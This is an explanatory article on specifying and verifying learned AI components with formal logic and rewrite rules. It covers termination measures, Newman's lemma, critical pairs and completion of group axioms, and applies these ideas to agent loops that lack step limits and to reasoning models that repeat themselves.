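# Specifying learned AI components with formal logic and rewrite rules

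## Specifications, rewrite rules, proof systems and learned components

A formal specification states precisely, in a mathematical language, what a system must or must not do. It is separate from the system, so a machine can compare the two. Formal verification is the practice of making this comparison by proof. It developed around programs and circuits, where a person chose every line or gate. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers set by a training procedure.

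*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual verification procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check, and outputs yes or no. A "no" typically comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that breaks the property. With a "yes", some tools also supply a certificate, a record of the proof that a small separate program can check without repeating the search.

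### Specification, implementation, tests and training objective

An implementation is what produces the output. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) uses a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib to show how an implementation differs from a specification. Some histograms ran off the edge of their plot because the library computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The repaired function takes a list of points and returns four bounds, xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax. Its specification requires that every point lie within the bounds and that each bound equal a coordinate of at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box a million units wide would count as correct if it contained every point. The implementation is a loop that starts with the first point and widens the bounds as it goes through the others. A programmer could replace the loop with code that sorts the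 coordinates, and the specification would stay the same.

A test suite is a finite list of inputs with expected results. Passing it shows that none of those inputs triggers a bug, but as *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) points out, it does not show what happens on other inputs. To measure how much this matters in practice, Ma and colleagues used an automated pipeline to produce formal specifications for 500 real software issues and had Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from Anthropic, write the repairs. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test still had a counterexample to the specification.

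A proof covers every input that the specification admits, but it guarantees only what the specification states. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example. A small Java function swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a specification for it that covered only lowercase input and required only that the result be a capital letter. A function that turned every lowercase letter into Q would have met this specification. The verifier OpenJML accepted it. OpenJML also accepts "ensures true", which every program meets.

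*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) defines faithfulness by comparing the set of behaviours that the original requirement allows with the set that the specification allows. The specification is faithful if the two sets are equal, and too weak if its set is larger. Faithfulness is hard to prove because the requirement usually exists only in ordinary language, and a proof can relate only formal objects to each other.

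*Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) argues that engineers should write and review the specification and treat the code as output to regenerate at will. This proposal has become popular now that language models write so much code, and the results of Ma and colleagues partly support it. Given a correct formal specification, the model resolved 95.1% of the issues instead of 85.0%. When the model had to write its own specification, the gain disappeared, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed specified only part of the required behaviour.

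A training objective looks more like a specification than it is. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the usual one as

L(w) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ℓ(w, (xᵢ, yᵢ)) + λ · R(w)

Here w stands for the network's weights, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are m training examples with their correct labels, ℓ measures how badly the network does on one example, and the last term favours simpler weights. Training searches for a w that makes L small. A specification of the same network f has a different shape:

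for all x: if P(x), then Q(x, f(x))

The precondition P is a condition on the input, and the postcondition Q is a condition on the output. The objective is an average over m examples and can be met to varying degrees. The specification covers every input that satisfies P, most of which appear in no data set, and it does not hold if even one of them violates it.

A network is robust if small changes to its input cause only small changes to its output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that even very accurate image classifiers lack this property, and that pixel changes no person would notice can change their answer. They argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs outside the data. Researchers can add a penalty to the training objective for violations near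 each training example, a technique that *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) develops. The penalty makes the property more likely to hold, but a verifier is still needed to establish that it does.

### Terms, rules and normal forms

Rewrite rules are a way to write specifications that a machine can also run. They act on terms, which are expressions built from symbols and variables. Take three symbols: 0, which needs no argument; s, for "successor", which needs one; and +, which needs two. The number one is then s(0), two is s(s(0)), and three is s(s(s(0))). A variable such as x can stand for any term. Two rules define addition:

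- 0 + x → x
- s(x) + y → s(x + y)

The lecture notes *Operational methods in semantics* (Amadio, 2025) include two rules for addition. The first turns 0 + x into x, and the second turns (x + 1) + y into (x + y) + 1.

In general a rewrite rule l → r is an instruction to replace any instance of the pattern l by the matching instance of r. Every variable in r must also occur in l, since otherwise the rule would not determine what to put in its place. To apply a rule, one looks for a match, which consists of a subterm of the given term and a choice of terms for the variables of l that makes l identical to that subterm. One then puts r in the subterm's place, with the same choice for the variables, and leaves everything around it alone. Two plus one, or s(s(0)) + s(0), goes like this:

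1. The whole term matches the left side of the successor rule, with x = s(0) and y = s(0). The result is s(s(0) + s(0)).
2. Inside the outer s, the subterm s(0) + s(0) matches the successor rule again, this time with x = 0 and y = s(0). The result is s(s(0 + s(0))).
3. The subterm 0 + s(0) matches the zero rule, with x = s(0). The result is s(s(s(0))).

No plus sign remains, so neither rule applies. A term to which no rule applies is called a normal form, and this one is the answer, three. The successor rule moved one s at a time out of the first number, and the zero rule then removed the remaining zero and the plus sign.

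Some programming languages work this way. *Programming and Symbolic Computation in Maude* (Durán, Eker and colleagues, 2019) describes one of them. A functional program in Maude is a set of equations that the interpreter applies from left to right, and the value of an expression is its normal form. The rewriting has to stop (termination), and the order of the steps must not change the result (confluence). The rules then serve as both specification and implementation. Specification and implementation remain distinct, however, because a chip designer can build an adder out of binary circuits and still use the two rules to state what the circuit must compute.

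A rule, unlike an equation, has a direction. The equation 0 + x = x permits replacing 0 + s(0) by s(0) and s(0) by 0 + s(0), while the rule 0 + x → x permits only the first replacement. A set of equations and everything that follows from them by replacing equals with equals form an equational theory. Turning the equations in the set into rules means choosing a direction for each. The choice is sometimes obvious, but Amadio notes that it is not for (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), and x + y = y + x is worse, because the rule x + y → y + x applies to its own result. Maude lets the programmer declare such laws separately, and the interpreter takes them into account when it looks for matches.

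### Proof systems, soundness and completeness

A proof system consists of axioms, which are assumed, and inference rules, which derive new statements from those already established. Goguen (2021), in *Theorem Proving and Algebra*, compares it to a game in which the axioms are the opening position, each inference is a move, and the player wins by reaching the statement to be proved. Proof systems are useful because a machine can check each inference.

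The inference rules for equations allow substituting terms for variables, replacing part of a term with an equal term, reversing an equation and chaining equations together. The three steps above become a proof that s(s(0)) + s(0) = s(s(s(0))) when the arrows are read as equals signs. A program can check the proof by confirming that each step matches a rule, without any other information about numbers.

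A proof system is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement of the kind it handles. Equational logic is both sound and complete if an equation counts as true when it holds in every model of the axioms. A model is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which the axioms hold. The ordinary numbers are one model of the two addition equations, but there are others.

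The two addition equations do not suffice to prove x + 0 = x. We can show this by adding two distinct objects, a and b, to the ordinary numbers. Let s(a) = a and s(b) = b, let a + y and b + y both equal b for every y, and let n + a = a and n + b = b for every ordinary number n. Both addition equations still hold in this model, but a + 0 = b, so x + 0 = x fails for x = a. A sound system therefore cannot derive x + 0 = x from these axioms.

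The equation x + 0 = x is true for the ordinary numbers alone. Induction proves it, since 0 + 0 = 0, and if x + 0 = x then s(x) + 0 = s(x + 0) = s(x). Induction is valid here because every ordinary number comes from 0 by applying s, which is not true of a and b. Goguen stresses this difference between truth in all models and truth in one intended model, because most applications in computing concern the intended one. A proof system generally cannot prove everything that is true in the intended model. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no sound proof system with machine-checkable proofs can prove every truth about the natural numbers with addition and multiplication.

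Verifiers can also be sound or complete. A sound verifier accepts only true statements, so it never passes a system that breaks its specification. A complete verifier can prove every true statement of the kind it handles, while an incomplete one sometimes fails to verify a correct system.

### Learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from trained numerical weights and not from rules that a person wrote. The most common kind is a neural network. The simplest networks to reason about are ReLU networks, which alternate linear maps with the function ρ(x) = max(0, x). Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and applies ρ. A network with two inputs and two neurons is the formula

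N(x₁, x₂) = v₁ · ρ(a₁x₁ + b₁x₂ + c₁) + v₂ · ρ(a₂x₁ + b₂x₂ + c₂) + d

Nine numbers determine the network. With suitable values, it computes ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂ − x₁), which is the distance between x₁ and x₂ because ρ turns any negative difference into zero. In larger networks, the outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next.

Training seldom produces weights as tidy as these. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, sets two networks of three neurons side by side. One is ρ(x₁ − x₂) + ρ(x₂) − ρ(−x₂), which a little algebra shows to be the larger of x₁ and x₂. The other has the same shape and less friendly weights:

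0.24 · ρ(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84 · ρ(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97 · ρ(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07

On the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), the network returns 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, which again looks like the maximum with small errors. But on (−5, −3) all three neurons return zero and the output is 0.07, while the maximum is −3. The fourth test refutes the specification that the first three suggested, even though the network is small enough to write on one line.

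A language model is a function from a sequence of tokens to next-token probabilities. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the vocabulary, a neural network computes a score from the sequence so far, and a function called softmax turns the scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

With a vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. To produce text, a program has to choose a token, append it to the sequence and call the function again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same text if ties are broken in a fixed way and the computed scores are the same each time. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities.

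Two rules define addition, and a reader can say what each of them means and why it is right. A network's definition is equally exact, since the weights and the formula determine the output for every input. But it consists of numbers, billions of them in a large language model, and nobody has attached a meaning to a weight such as 0.33 or −0.1. Often the task has no exact description either. Bollig remarks that anyone who could write down when a picture shows a dog would probably not need the network. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) doubt that engineers can completely specify the behaviour of a learning-enabled system at the level of the model. They would concentrate formal reasoning on the components and properties whose correctness engineers can state. What can people still specify and prove about a component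 whose definition is a long list of numbers with no stated meaning?

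## Termination: does the rewriting stop?

A set of rewrite rules terminates if no infinite sequence of rewrite steps exists. This must hold for every starting term and every choice of which rule to apply where, so a program can apply terminating rules in any order and always reach a normal form. Absar (2026), in *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories*, also calls termination strong normalisation. Weak normalisation requires only that at least one sequence of steps from each term reaches a normal form, even if other sequences go on forever.

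Absar illustrates non-termination with the rules a → b, b → a and b → c. No rule applies to c, and both a and b can reach it, so rewriting can finish from any term. This makes the rules weakly normalising. They do not terminate, however, because a program that always applies b → a instead of b → c will alternate between a and b forever.

A time limit stops the program that runs the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules themselves terminate. MLIR is a toolkit for building compilers, including many that translate AI models into machine code. One of its rewriting programs applies rules until none applies or until it reaches a set number of iterations. Absar notes that a badly designed rule set can cycle until it reaches this limit. The output may then still contain terms to which rules apply.

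### Proof by a decreasing measure

Nobody can establish termination by running the rules, because there are infinitely many terms to start from. The usual proof assigns a natural number to every term in such a way that each rewrite step makes the number smaller. Natural numbers cannot decrease forever, so the steps must run out. Amadio treats this as the interpretation method: one interprets each symbol as a function on numbers, and the value of a whole term follows. For the two addition rules, these functions work:

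- [0] = 1
- [s](x) = x + 1
- [+](x, y) = 2x + y

Each rule must have a larger value on the left than on the right, whatever numbers the variables stand for.

- For 0 + x → x, the left side is 2·1 + x = x + 2 and the right side is x. The value falls by 2.
- For s(x) + y → s(x + y), the left side is 2(x + 1) + y = 2x + y + 2 and the right side is (2x + y) + 1. The value falls by 1.

A rule may also apply deep inside a larger term. The whole term's value still falls, because each of the functions gives a smaller result when any of its arguments gets smaller. The computation of two plus one from the previous section gives these values:

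| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| s(s(0)) + s(0) | 2·3 + 2 = 8 |
| s(s(0) + s(0)) | (2·2 + 2) + 1 = 7 |
| s(s(0 + s(0))) | (2·1 + 2) + 2 = 6 |
| s(s(s(0))) | 4 |

The starting value also limits the number of steps. No term has a value below 1, so a term with value 8 can be rewritten at most seven times, in any order, and this computation took three steps.

The factor 2 means that an s adds more to the measure inside the left side of a sum than outside the sum. The successor rule moves an s outwards, so applying it lowers the measure. Counting symbols would be simpler, but the count would stay the same when the rule applies, because s(x) + y and s(x + y) contain the same symbols.

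The rule x + y → y + x has no such measure. It turns 0 + s(0) into s(0) + 0 and then back, so each term would need a larger value than the other. With this rule added to the other two, the system can still compute every sum without using it, but a program that does use it may never finish.

### What automatic provers do

No algorithm can decide, for every finite set of rewrite rules, whether it terminates. This is because rewrite rules can simulate any computer program. If a term represents the program's memory and a rule represents each instruction, running the program amounts to rewriting the term. An algorithm that decided termination for all rule sets would therefore also settle questions about whether programs halt, which Turing proved no algorithm can do in general. Termination is undecidable even for systems with a single rule.

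Automatic termination provers therefore search for a proof of some restricted form and give up if they do not find one. Suppose a prover tries only linear functions, with [0] = z, [s](x) = x + d and [+](x, y) = ax + by + c. The zero rule requires az + bx + c > x for every x, which holds when b is at least 1 and az + c is positive. The successor rule requires

a(x + d) + by + c > (ax + by + c) + d

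which simplifies to ad > d, so d must be positive and a at least 2. The smallest choices give the measure above. A constraint solver can do this search for hundreds of rules, and a separate program can check the resulting functions with a little algebra.

A prover restricted to linear functions cannot prove that multiplication terminates, so it would return "don't know" for a system that does terminate. The successor rule for multiplication, s(x) · y → y + (x · y), has one more y on the right than on the left. If y is large enough, the extra copy adds more to a linear function's value than removing one s subtracts. Interpreting x · y as 3xy solves the problem, since 3(x + 1)y = 3xy + 3y is larger than 2y + 3xy. Provers also search for evidence that a system does not terminate, such as a term that rewrites to something containing a copy of itself.

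### Agents that call a model in a loop

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly. When the model's output contains a request for a tool, such as a web search, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. The loop ends when the output contains no such request. No quantity in this process has to shrink from one round to the next. The text grows in every round, and nobody has proved anything relevant about the network whose output determines when the loop ends.

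Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in published code in *When Agents Do Not Stop*. Their example comes from the open-source project bisheng, where a loop continues as long as the model's reply ends in a tool call. Each web search adds two messages to the history, and the next call sends the longer history to the model. The code has no timeout or limit on the number of calls, and its break statement exits only an inner loop.

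Popular agent frameworks supply limits, such as a maximum number of turns, but according to Hou and colleagues, developers leave them out, set them to values that have no effect, or attach them somewhere other than the part of the program that repeats. Their tool, IAL-Scan, reads the source code without running it, reconstructs which calls can lead back to themselves, and checks whether a limit covers each such path. It reported 74 problems in 6,549 repositories, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Those projects make up under 1% of the repositories, but this is a minimum, because the tool cannot detect an agent that repeats itself without making progress unless the code's structure reveals it.

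### A calculus with a bounded loop

Liu (2026), in *λA*, builds the limit into a formal language for agents. The language, published in April 2026, extends the lambda calculus, a notation for functions in which evaluation is itself a form of rewriting. The expression λx. e is the function that takes x and returns e, and applying it to a value v means replacing x by v in e. Liu adds constructs for model calls, tool calls, memory and a bounded loop, fixₙ, which follows two rules:

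- fix₀ e v → v
- fixₙ e v → e (λx. fixₙ₋₁ e x) v, for n > 0

Here v is the agent's current state and e is the body of the loop. The body receives the state and a function it can call to run the loop again. That function is the same loop with its counter lowered by one. When the counter reaches zero, the loop returns the current state. An agent whose configuration file sets a maximum of 20 steps becomes a fix₂₀ term.

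Liu's termination theorem states that, for all n, e and v, evaluating fixₙ e v takes at most n unfoldings (uses of the second rule). It assumes that every model and tool call returns. The proof is by induction on n. With n = 0 there is nothing to unfold. Otherwise the loop unfolds once, and the body calls the loop again with counter n − 1. That call takes at most n − 1 unfoldings, for a total of at most n.

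The induction depends on a remark that the body can call the loop "at most once per unfolding". Nothing in the language enforces this. The typing rule requires only that e have type (τ → τ) → (τ → τ), meaning that it takes a function from states to states and returns another. The body

λs. λx. s (s x)

has this type and calls the loop twice. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings, then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2·U(n − 1), which gives U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. A limit of 3 allows seven unfoldings, and a limit of 20 allows 1,048,575. The bound in the theorem is therefore wrong for some well-typed programs.

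The loop still stops. Since the counter falls each time, fixₙ e is shorthand for e(e(…e(id)…)), with n copies of e around the function id, which returns its input. This expression is finite and has no recursion. Every well-typed term of the simply typed lambda calculus terminates, a standard result to which Amadio devotes a section. The result applies here if e is well typed, a condition missing from the theorem as stated, and if we leave out Liu's memory construct and treat model and tool calls as functions that always return. The bound of n is also correct for the agents that Liu's compiler produces from ordinary configuration files, because each branch of their loop either finishes or calls the loop once.

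The mistake matters more for cost than for stopping. Liu proves in a second theorem that a run costs at most n times the price of its most expensive call, and calculates that 20 steps at one cent per call cost at most $0.20. If the body makes one model call and then calls the loop twice, the same limit allows more than a million model calls, costing about $10,486. Liu also counts one call per round in the proof, although a typical round has a model call followed by a tool call. Liu's experiments use 2n instead. A research agent with a limit of 20 had a predicted maximum of 40 calls and made 15.

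Liu reports checking the core theorems, including termination, in the proof checker Coq. Liu calls this mechanisation partial in the abstract, giving 1,567 lines and 43 completed proofs, but full in a later section, giving 1,519 lines and 42 proofs. The paper does not include the Coq version of the termination theorem, and Liu states in a footnote that the files will not be released until publication. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the checked theorem includes the bound n, assumes a single call, or establishes only that evaluation stops. The Coq development also treats model and tool calls as functions that always return a result, which Liu concedes may not hold for real services with timeouts and rate limits.

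The paper describes the zero-step case in two incompatible ways. In the overview, fix₀ reduces to an error, a stuck term from which no evaluation can continue. In the formal rules, it returns its input. Liu also models the tool an agent uses to declare its task finished as a function that returns its input unchanged. Under the formal rules, an agent that has finished and an agent that has run out of steps therefore both return their current state. Users cannot tell from the output alone which happened, whereas an error would be visible.

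A step cap guarantees that the agent stops, but not that it has done what the user asked, so Liu separates clean termination from "forced truncation". For example, a travel-booking agent stopped after its twentieth step may have booked the flight but not the hotel.

Liu also wrote a lint tool, a program that looks for likely mistakes in a file without running it, and applied it to 835 agent configurations from GitHub. It found 786 of them, or 94.1%, structurally incomplete, which means that the configuration file alone does not define a complete term of the calculus. The most common complaint, in 483 files, was that the agent had no tool for ending its loop. But many frameworks handle this in Python code outside the configuration file, and when Liu took that into account, the 483 cases split up as follows:

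| How the loop can end | Configurations |
|---|---|
| The framework's own code ends it | 300 |
| Only a step limit ends it | 95 |
| The tool found no way to end it | 88 |

The last row, about one configuration in ten, is a better estimate of the risk of endless looping than the headline figure. Liu inspected 50 reported errors by hand, leaving out the framework CrewAI, which keeps its tools in Python by design. In 27 cases the item reported missing was really missing, a precision of 54%. When the tool also read the accompanying Python code, precision rose to 96% on the same sample and to 100% on a larger sample of 175. The 100% figure is less reliable than it looks, because Liu judged the CrewAI cases from general knowledge of the framework without inspecting each file.

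### Reasoning models that do not finish

Liu's theorem assumes that each model call returns. That assumption is less safe for reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Some of them repeat the same passage until an external limit stops them.

Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured looping on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. They took 20 responses per problem from each of several open models at each of six temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, and zero means greedy decoding. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared at least 20 times.

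At low temperature, every reasoning model tested looped, and smaller models looped more often. In one model family, the rate was 76% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 37% for one with 32 billion. Looping was also more common on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the 20 hardest problems and 13% at the 20 easiest. Averaged over all problems, it looped in 30% of responses, while QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate, looped in 4%.

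A small model that imitated its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. In their example of one such error, the training text takes the correct next step in a proof with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. If the small model cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct in which situation, training will at best teach it to spread the 0.7 evenly, giving each step 0.14. Restating the fact keeps its 0.3 and becomes the most probable option. Greedy decoding therefore picks it, and the next decision is much the same. Raising the temperature breaks most loops but does not correct the probabilities, and the small models still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

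How often a model loops also depends heavily on the task. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) assembled 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, including long division, square roots to many digits, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes. Looping rates on these tasks ranged from 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 in its thinking mode to 62% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. On the 2025 AIME problems, the same two models looped in 0% and 6.7% of cases. Commercial models generally looped less than open ones, though all of them are from 2025 and newer models may behave differently. Duan and colleagues see no significant relation between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. Duan and colleagues' figures are mixed, with rates falling from 62% to 50% as the distilled Qwen models grow from 7 to 32 billion parameters, but staying near 30% for the Qwen3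 models from 8 to 32 billion.

Counting repetitions is an imperfect test for runs that do not end. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) has a separate category for responses in which the model never repeats itself word for word but is still correcting itself when the token budget runs out. Another category covers responses that a loop detector flagged but that then ended without intervention.

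The other option is to count the runs that hit a limit. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave 200 older AIME problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with greedy decoding and a limit of 10,000 tokens. The model completed its reasoning on 113 problems, after about 4,100 tokens on average, and answered 96.5% of them correctly. It reached the limit on the other 87 (43.5%) and answered only 11.5% of those correctly. Oladri and colleagues write that these runs "never terminate", but the experiment can't show that, because a run that would have ended after 12,000 tokens looks the same as one that would have gone on forever. When they repeated the experiment with the same settings, the model reached the limit on 38% of problems. Greedy decoding should have reproduced the first results exactly, so something else in the set-up, perhaps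 rounding in the arithmetic, must have changed the outcome.

Developers now treat such limits as necessary. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 kept reasoning indefinitely on a noticeable share of prompts. Without a limit, their benchmark scores were close to zero. The evaluators forced the reasoning to end after 32,000 tokens, a limit the report describes as generous but arbitrary. *Jais 3* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent loops through training. The developers collect the model's own looping responses, find the token at which each loop begins, and train the model to prefer other tokens that it had already ranked as plausible at that point.

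A token limit has the same weakness as a step limit. In *The Copy Ceiling* (2026), a reasoning model had to fit its reasoning and its answer into one token allowance. On 42 of 234 first attempts (17.9%), the reasoning used up the allowance and the model returned nothing. A larger allowance with one retry reduced these failures to between 1.8% and 5.4%, depending on the experimental condition. Even the calls that produced no answer terminated, as Liu's theorem requires, and an agent that made them would have carried on with an empty string.

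## Confluence: does the order of steps change the result?

A program that applies terminating rules always reaches a normal form, but it can often choose between steps. If different choices led to different normal forms, two interpreters could correctly follow the same specification of addition and return different sums. Confluence prevents this. Write t →* u if t rewrites to u in any number of steps, including none. A set of rules is confluent if, whenever t →* u and t →* v, there is a term w with u →* w and v →* w.

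In a confluent system, each term has at most one normal form. No rule applies to a normal form, so two different normal forms could never rewrite to a common term, as confluence requires. If the system also terminates, each term has exactly one normal form, and the system is called convergent.

A program can also use convergent rules to decide whether an equation follows from them. Amadio proves that confluence is equivalent to the Church–Rosser property, which means that any two terms connected by a chain of rule applications, some forwards and some backwards, rewrite to a common term. The program can therefore rewrite both sides of the equation to normal form and check whether the results are identical, without ever applying a rule backwards.

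### Local confluence and Newman's lemma

Confluence is hard to check directly because the two computations may be of any length. Local confluence looks only one step ahead. It requires that if t → u and t → v, each in a single step, then u and v rewrite to a common term, in however many steps that takes. Four rules are enough to show that this is a weaker property:

- b → a
- b → c
- c → b
- c → d

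*Proving Program Properties as First-Order Satisfiability* (2018) uses this well-known system to demonstrate an automatic method for proving such properties, but the system is small enough to check by hand. Only b and c can be rewritten in more than one way. In one step, b rewrites to a or c, and c can still reach a by going back through b. Similarly, c rewrites to b or d in one step, and b can still reach d through c. The system is therefore locally confluent. But b rewrites to a in one step and to d in two, and no rule applies to a or d, so b has two normal forms.

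Each time, the two results meet only because one of them is rewritten back to the expression it came from. This cannot happen if the rules terminate. In 1942, Max Newman proved that a terminating and locally confluent system is confluent, a result now called Newman's lemma.

Amadio proves it by induction along the rewriting steps. Take a term t, and assume that confluence already holds from every term that t can reach in one or more steps. Termination justifies this assumption. If confluence failed somewhere, one could move from a failing term to a failing term further on, again and again, and the moves would have to run out at a term with no failing term after it. Now suppose that t rewrites to c₁ and to c₂. If either takes no steps, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise:

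1. Call the first steps t → b₁ and t → b₂, so that b₁ →* c₁ and b₂ →* c₂.
2. By local confluence, b₁ and b₂ both rewrite to some term d.
3. b₁ now reaches both c₁ and d. By assumption, these rewrite to a common term d′.
4. b₂ reaches d′ (through d) and c₂. By assumption, these rewrite to a common term d″.
5. So c₁ reaches d″ through d′, and c₂ reaches it too.

The induction does not work for the four rules above because b can reach itself. A locally confluent system can also fail to be confluent without a loop. In another of Amadio's examples, every natural number n rewrites to n + 1, every even number also rewrites to a, and every odd number also rewrites to b. No term repeats in a rewrite sequence, and every term can reach a normal form. The system is locally confluent because an even number that has been rewritten to the next odd number can still reach a after one more step, and odd numbers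 can reach b in the same way. But it is not confluent, because 0 rewrites to a directly and to b through 1.

### Critical pairs

Local confluence still concerns infinitely many terms, but for rewrite rules a finite check is enough, because two steps from the same term can be related in only three ways.

Two steps that apply to the same term may change separate parts of it, in which case doing both in either order gives the same result. One step may instead change a part that the other rule matches with a variable. The results can still be made to agree, though this may take extra steps. For example, the multiplication rule s(x) · y → y + (x · y) copies y, so a program that applies this rule first has to simplify y twice afterwards. In the remaining case, the left sides of the two rules overlap on symbols other than variables. The two results of rewriting the smallest term where this happens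 form a critical pair. A finite set of rules has finitely many critical pairs, and a finite terminating system is confluent exactly when the two terms of each pair "join", meaning they rewrite to a common term.

The two addition rules have no critical pairs, since the first number in a sum cannot both be 0 and begin with s. Suppose we add a rule that moves brackets to the right:

(x + y) + z → x + (y + z)

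The measure from the previous section, with [+](x, y) = 2x + y, shows that the three rules terminate. The left side of the new rule has the value 2(2x + y) + z = 4x + 2y + z and the right side has the value 2x + 2y + z, which is smaller by 2x. The new left side contains the sum x + y, and this inner sum can be an instance of either addition rule:

- The smallest overlap with the zero rule is (0 + y) + z. Applying the zero rule gives y + z. Moving the brackets gives 0 + (y + z), which the zero rule also turns into y + z.
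- The smallest overlap with the successor rule is (s(x) + y) + z. Applying the successor rule gives s(x + y) + z, then s((x + y) + z), and finally s(x + (y + z)). Moving the brackets first gives s(x) + (y + z), which becomes s(x + (y + z)) in one step.

The bracket rule also overlaps with itself, on ((w + x) + y) + z. Whether one starts with the inner or the outer brackets, the result is w + (x + (y + z)). All three pairs join, so the system is convergent and the extra rule changes no answers. For example, two plus one still has the normal form s(s(s(0))), whichever rules a program uses.

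A critical pair that does not join reveals a conflict between two rules, much as two instructions to an AI agent conflict when they demand different actions in the same situation. The absence of such pairs, however, proves confluence only for terminating rules. Lecture slides from ISR 2026, a school on rewriting, include an example that Gérard Huet gave in 1980:

- f(x, x) → a
- f(x, g(x)) → b
- c → g(c)

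No two left sides overlap. The first two could overlap only if some finite term were equal to g of itself, which is impossible. But the order of steps still changes the result for f(c, c). Applying the first rule immediately gives a. If the third rule first turns the second c into g(c), the term becomes f(c, g(c)), which the second rule rewrites to b.

Whether an algorithm can decide confluence also depends on the shape of the expressions. Campbell (2026), in *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting*, studies rules that replace one string of letters with another. If every rule shortens the string, rewriting always terminates, and an algorithm can decide confluence in polynomial time. Campbell proves that no algorithm can decide confluence if the letters are arranged in a circle instead of a line, even when the alphabet has only two letters and every rule shortens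 the string.

One of Campbell's examples has the single rule aba → b. It overlaps with itself on ababa, which becomes bba or abb. On a circle, these are the same arrangement, so the pair joins. But if the letters ab are added after ababa before the circle is closed, the two choices give bbaab and abbab. The rule does not apply to the first. In the second, the last two letters and the first one spell aba, so the rule applies again and leaves bbb. A later step on a circle can use letters from both ends of the string in this way, whereas on a line an overlap that joins will join whatever letters surround it. A search through all circles will eventually find a failure of confluence if there is one, but no general procedure can confirm that there is none. Campbell notes that a set of shortening rules can serve as an executable specification, so on circles there is no complete method for checking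 that such a specification gives unique answers.

### Completion

If a critical pair does not join, its two terms are still equal according to the equations behind the rules. One can therefore add this equality as a new rule. Knuth–Bendix completion, published in 1970, does so systematically:

1. Choose a direction for each equation.
2. Check that the resulting rules terminate.
3. Compute the critical pairs and rewrite both terms of each pair to normal form.
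4. Wherever the two normal forms differ, add the equation between them and start again.

Its best-known success is the theory of groups. A group has an operation ·, a neutral element e, and an inverse i(x) for every element x. The whole numbers with addition are one example, where e is 0 and i(x) is −x. Three axioms suffice:

- e · x = x
- i(x) · x = e
- (x · y) · z = x · (y · z)

When the axioms are read as left-to-right rules, the second and third overlap on (i(x) · x) · z. The second gives e · z and then z, while the third gives i(x) · (x · z), to which no rule applies. Completion therefore adds the rule i(x) · (x · z) → z. This rule overlaps with the second axiom on i(i(x)) · (i(x) · x), which yields i(i(x)) · e = x. It also overlaps with itself on i(i(x)) · (i(x) · (x · z)), which yields i(i(x)) · z = x · z. Setting z to e in the last equation gives i(i(x)) · e = x · e, so x · e = x.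 Completion has thus derived that e has no effect on the right, which the axioms state only for the left.

When it stops, after discarding rules that later ones make unnecessary, there are ten:

| Rules for e and inverses | Rules for products |
|---|---|
| e · x → x | (x · y) · z → x · (y · z) |
| x · e → x | i(x) · (x · y) → y |
| i(x) · x → e | x · (i(x) · y) → y |
| x · i(x) → e | i(x · y) → i(y) · i(x) |
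| i(e) → e | i(i(x)) → x |

Amadio starts from five equations, including the right-hand laws, and arrives at the same ten rules. A program can use these rules to decide whether any given equation follows from the group axioms. For example, to test i(x · i(y)) = y · i(x), it rewrites the left side to i(i(y)) · i(x) and then to y · i(x), which is the right side.

Completion can fail in two ways. First, it may derive an equation that has no suitable direction. This happens with the distributive laws x · (y + z) = (x · y) + (x · z) and (u + v) · w = (u · w) + (v · w). Both apply to (u + v) · (y + z), and they lead to sums of the same four products, arranged differently:

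- ((u · y) + (v · y)) + ((u · z) + (v · z))
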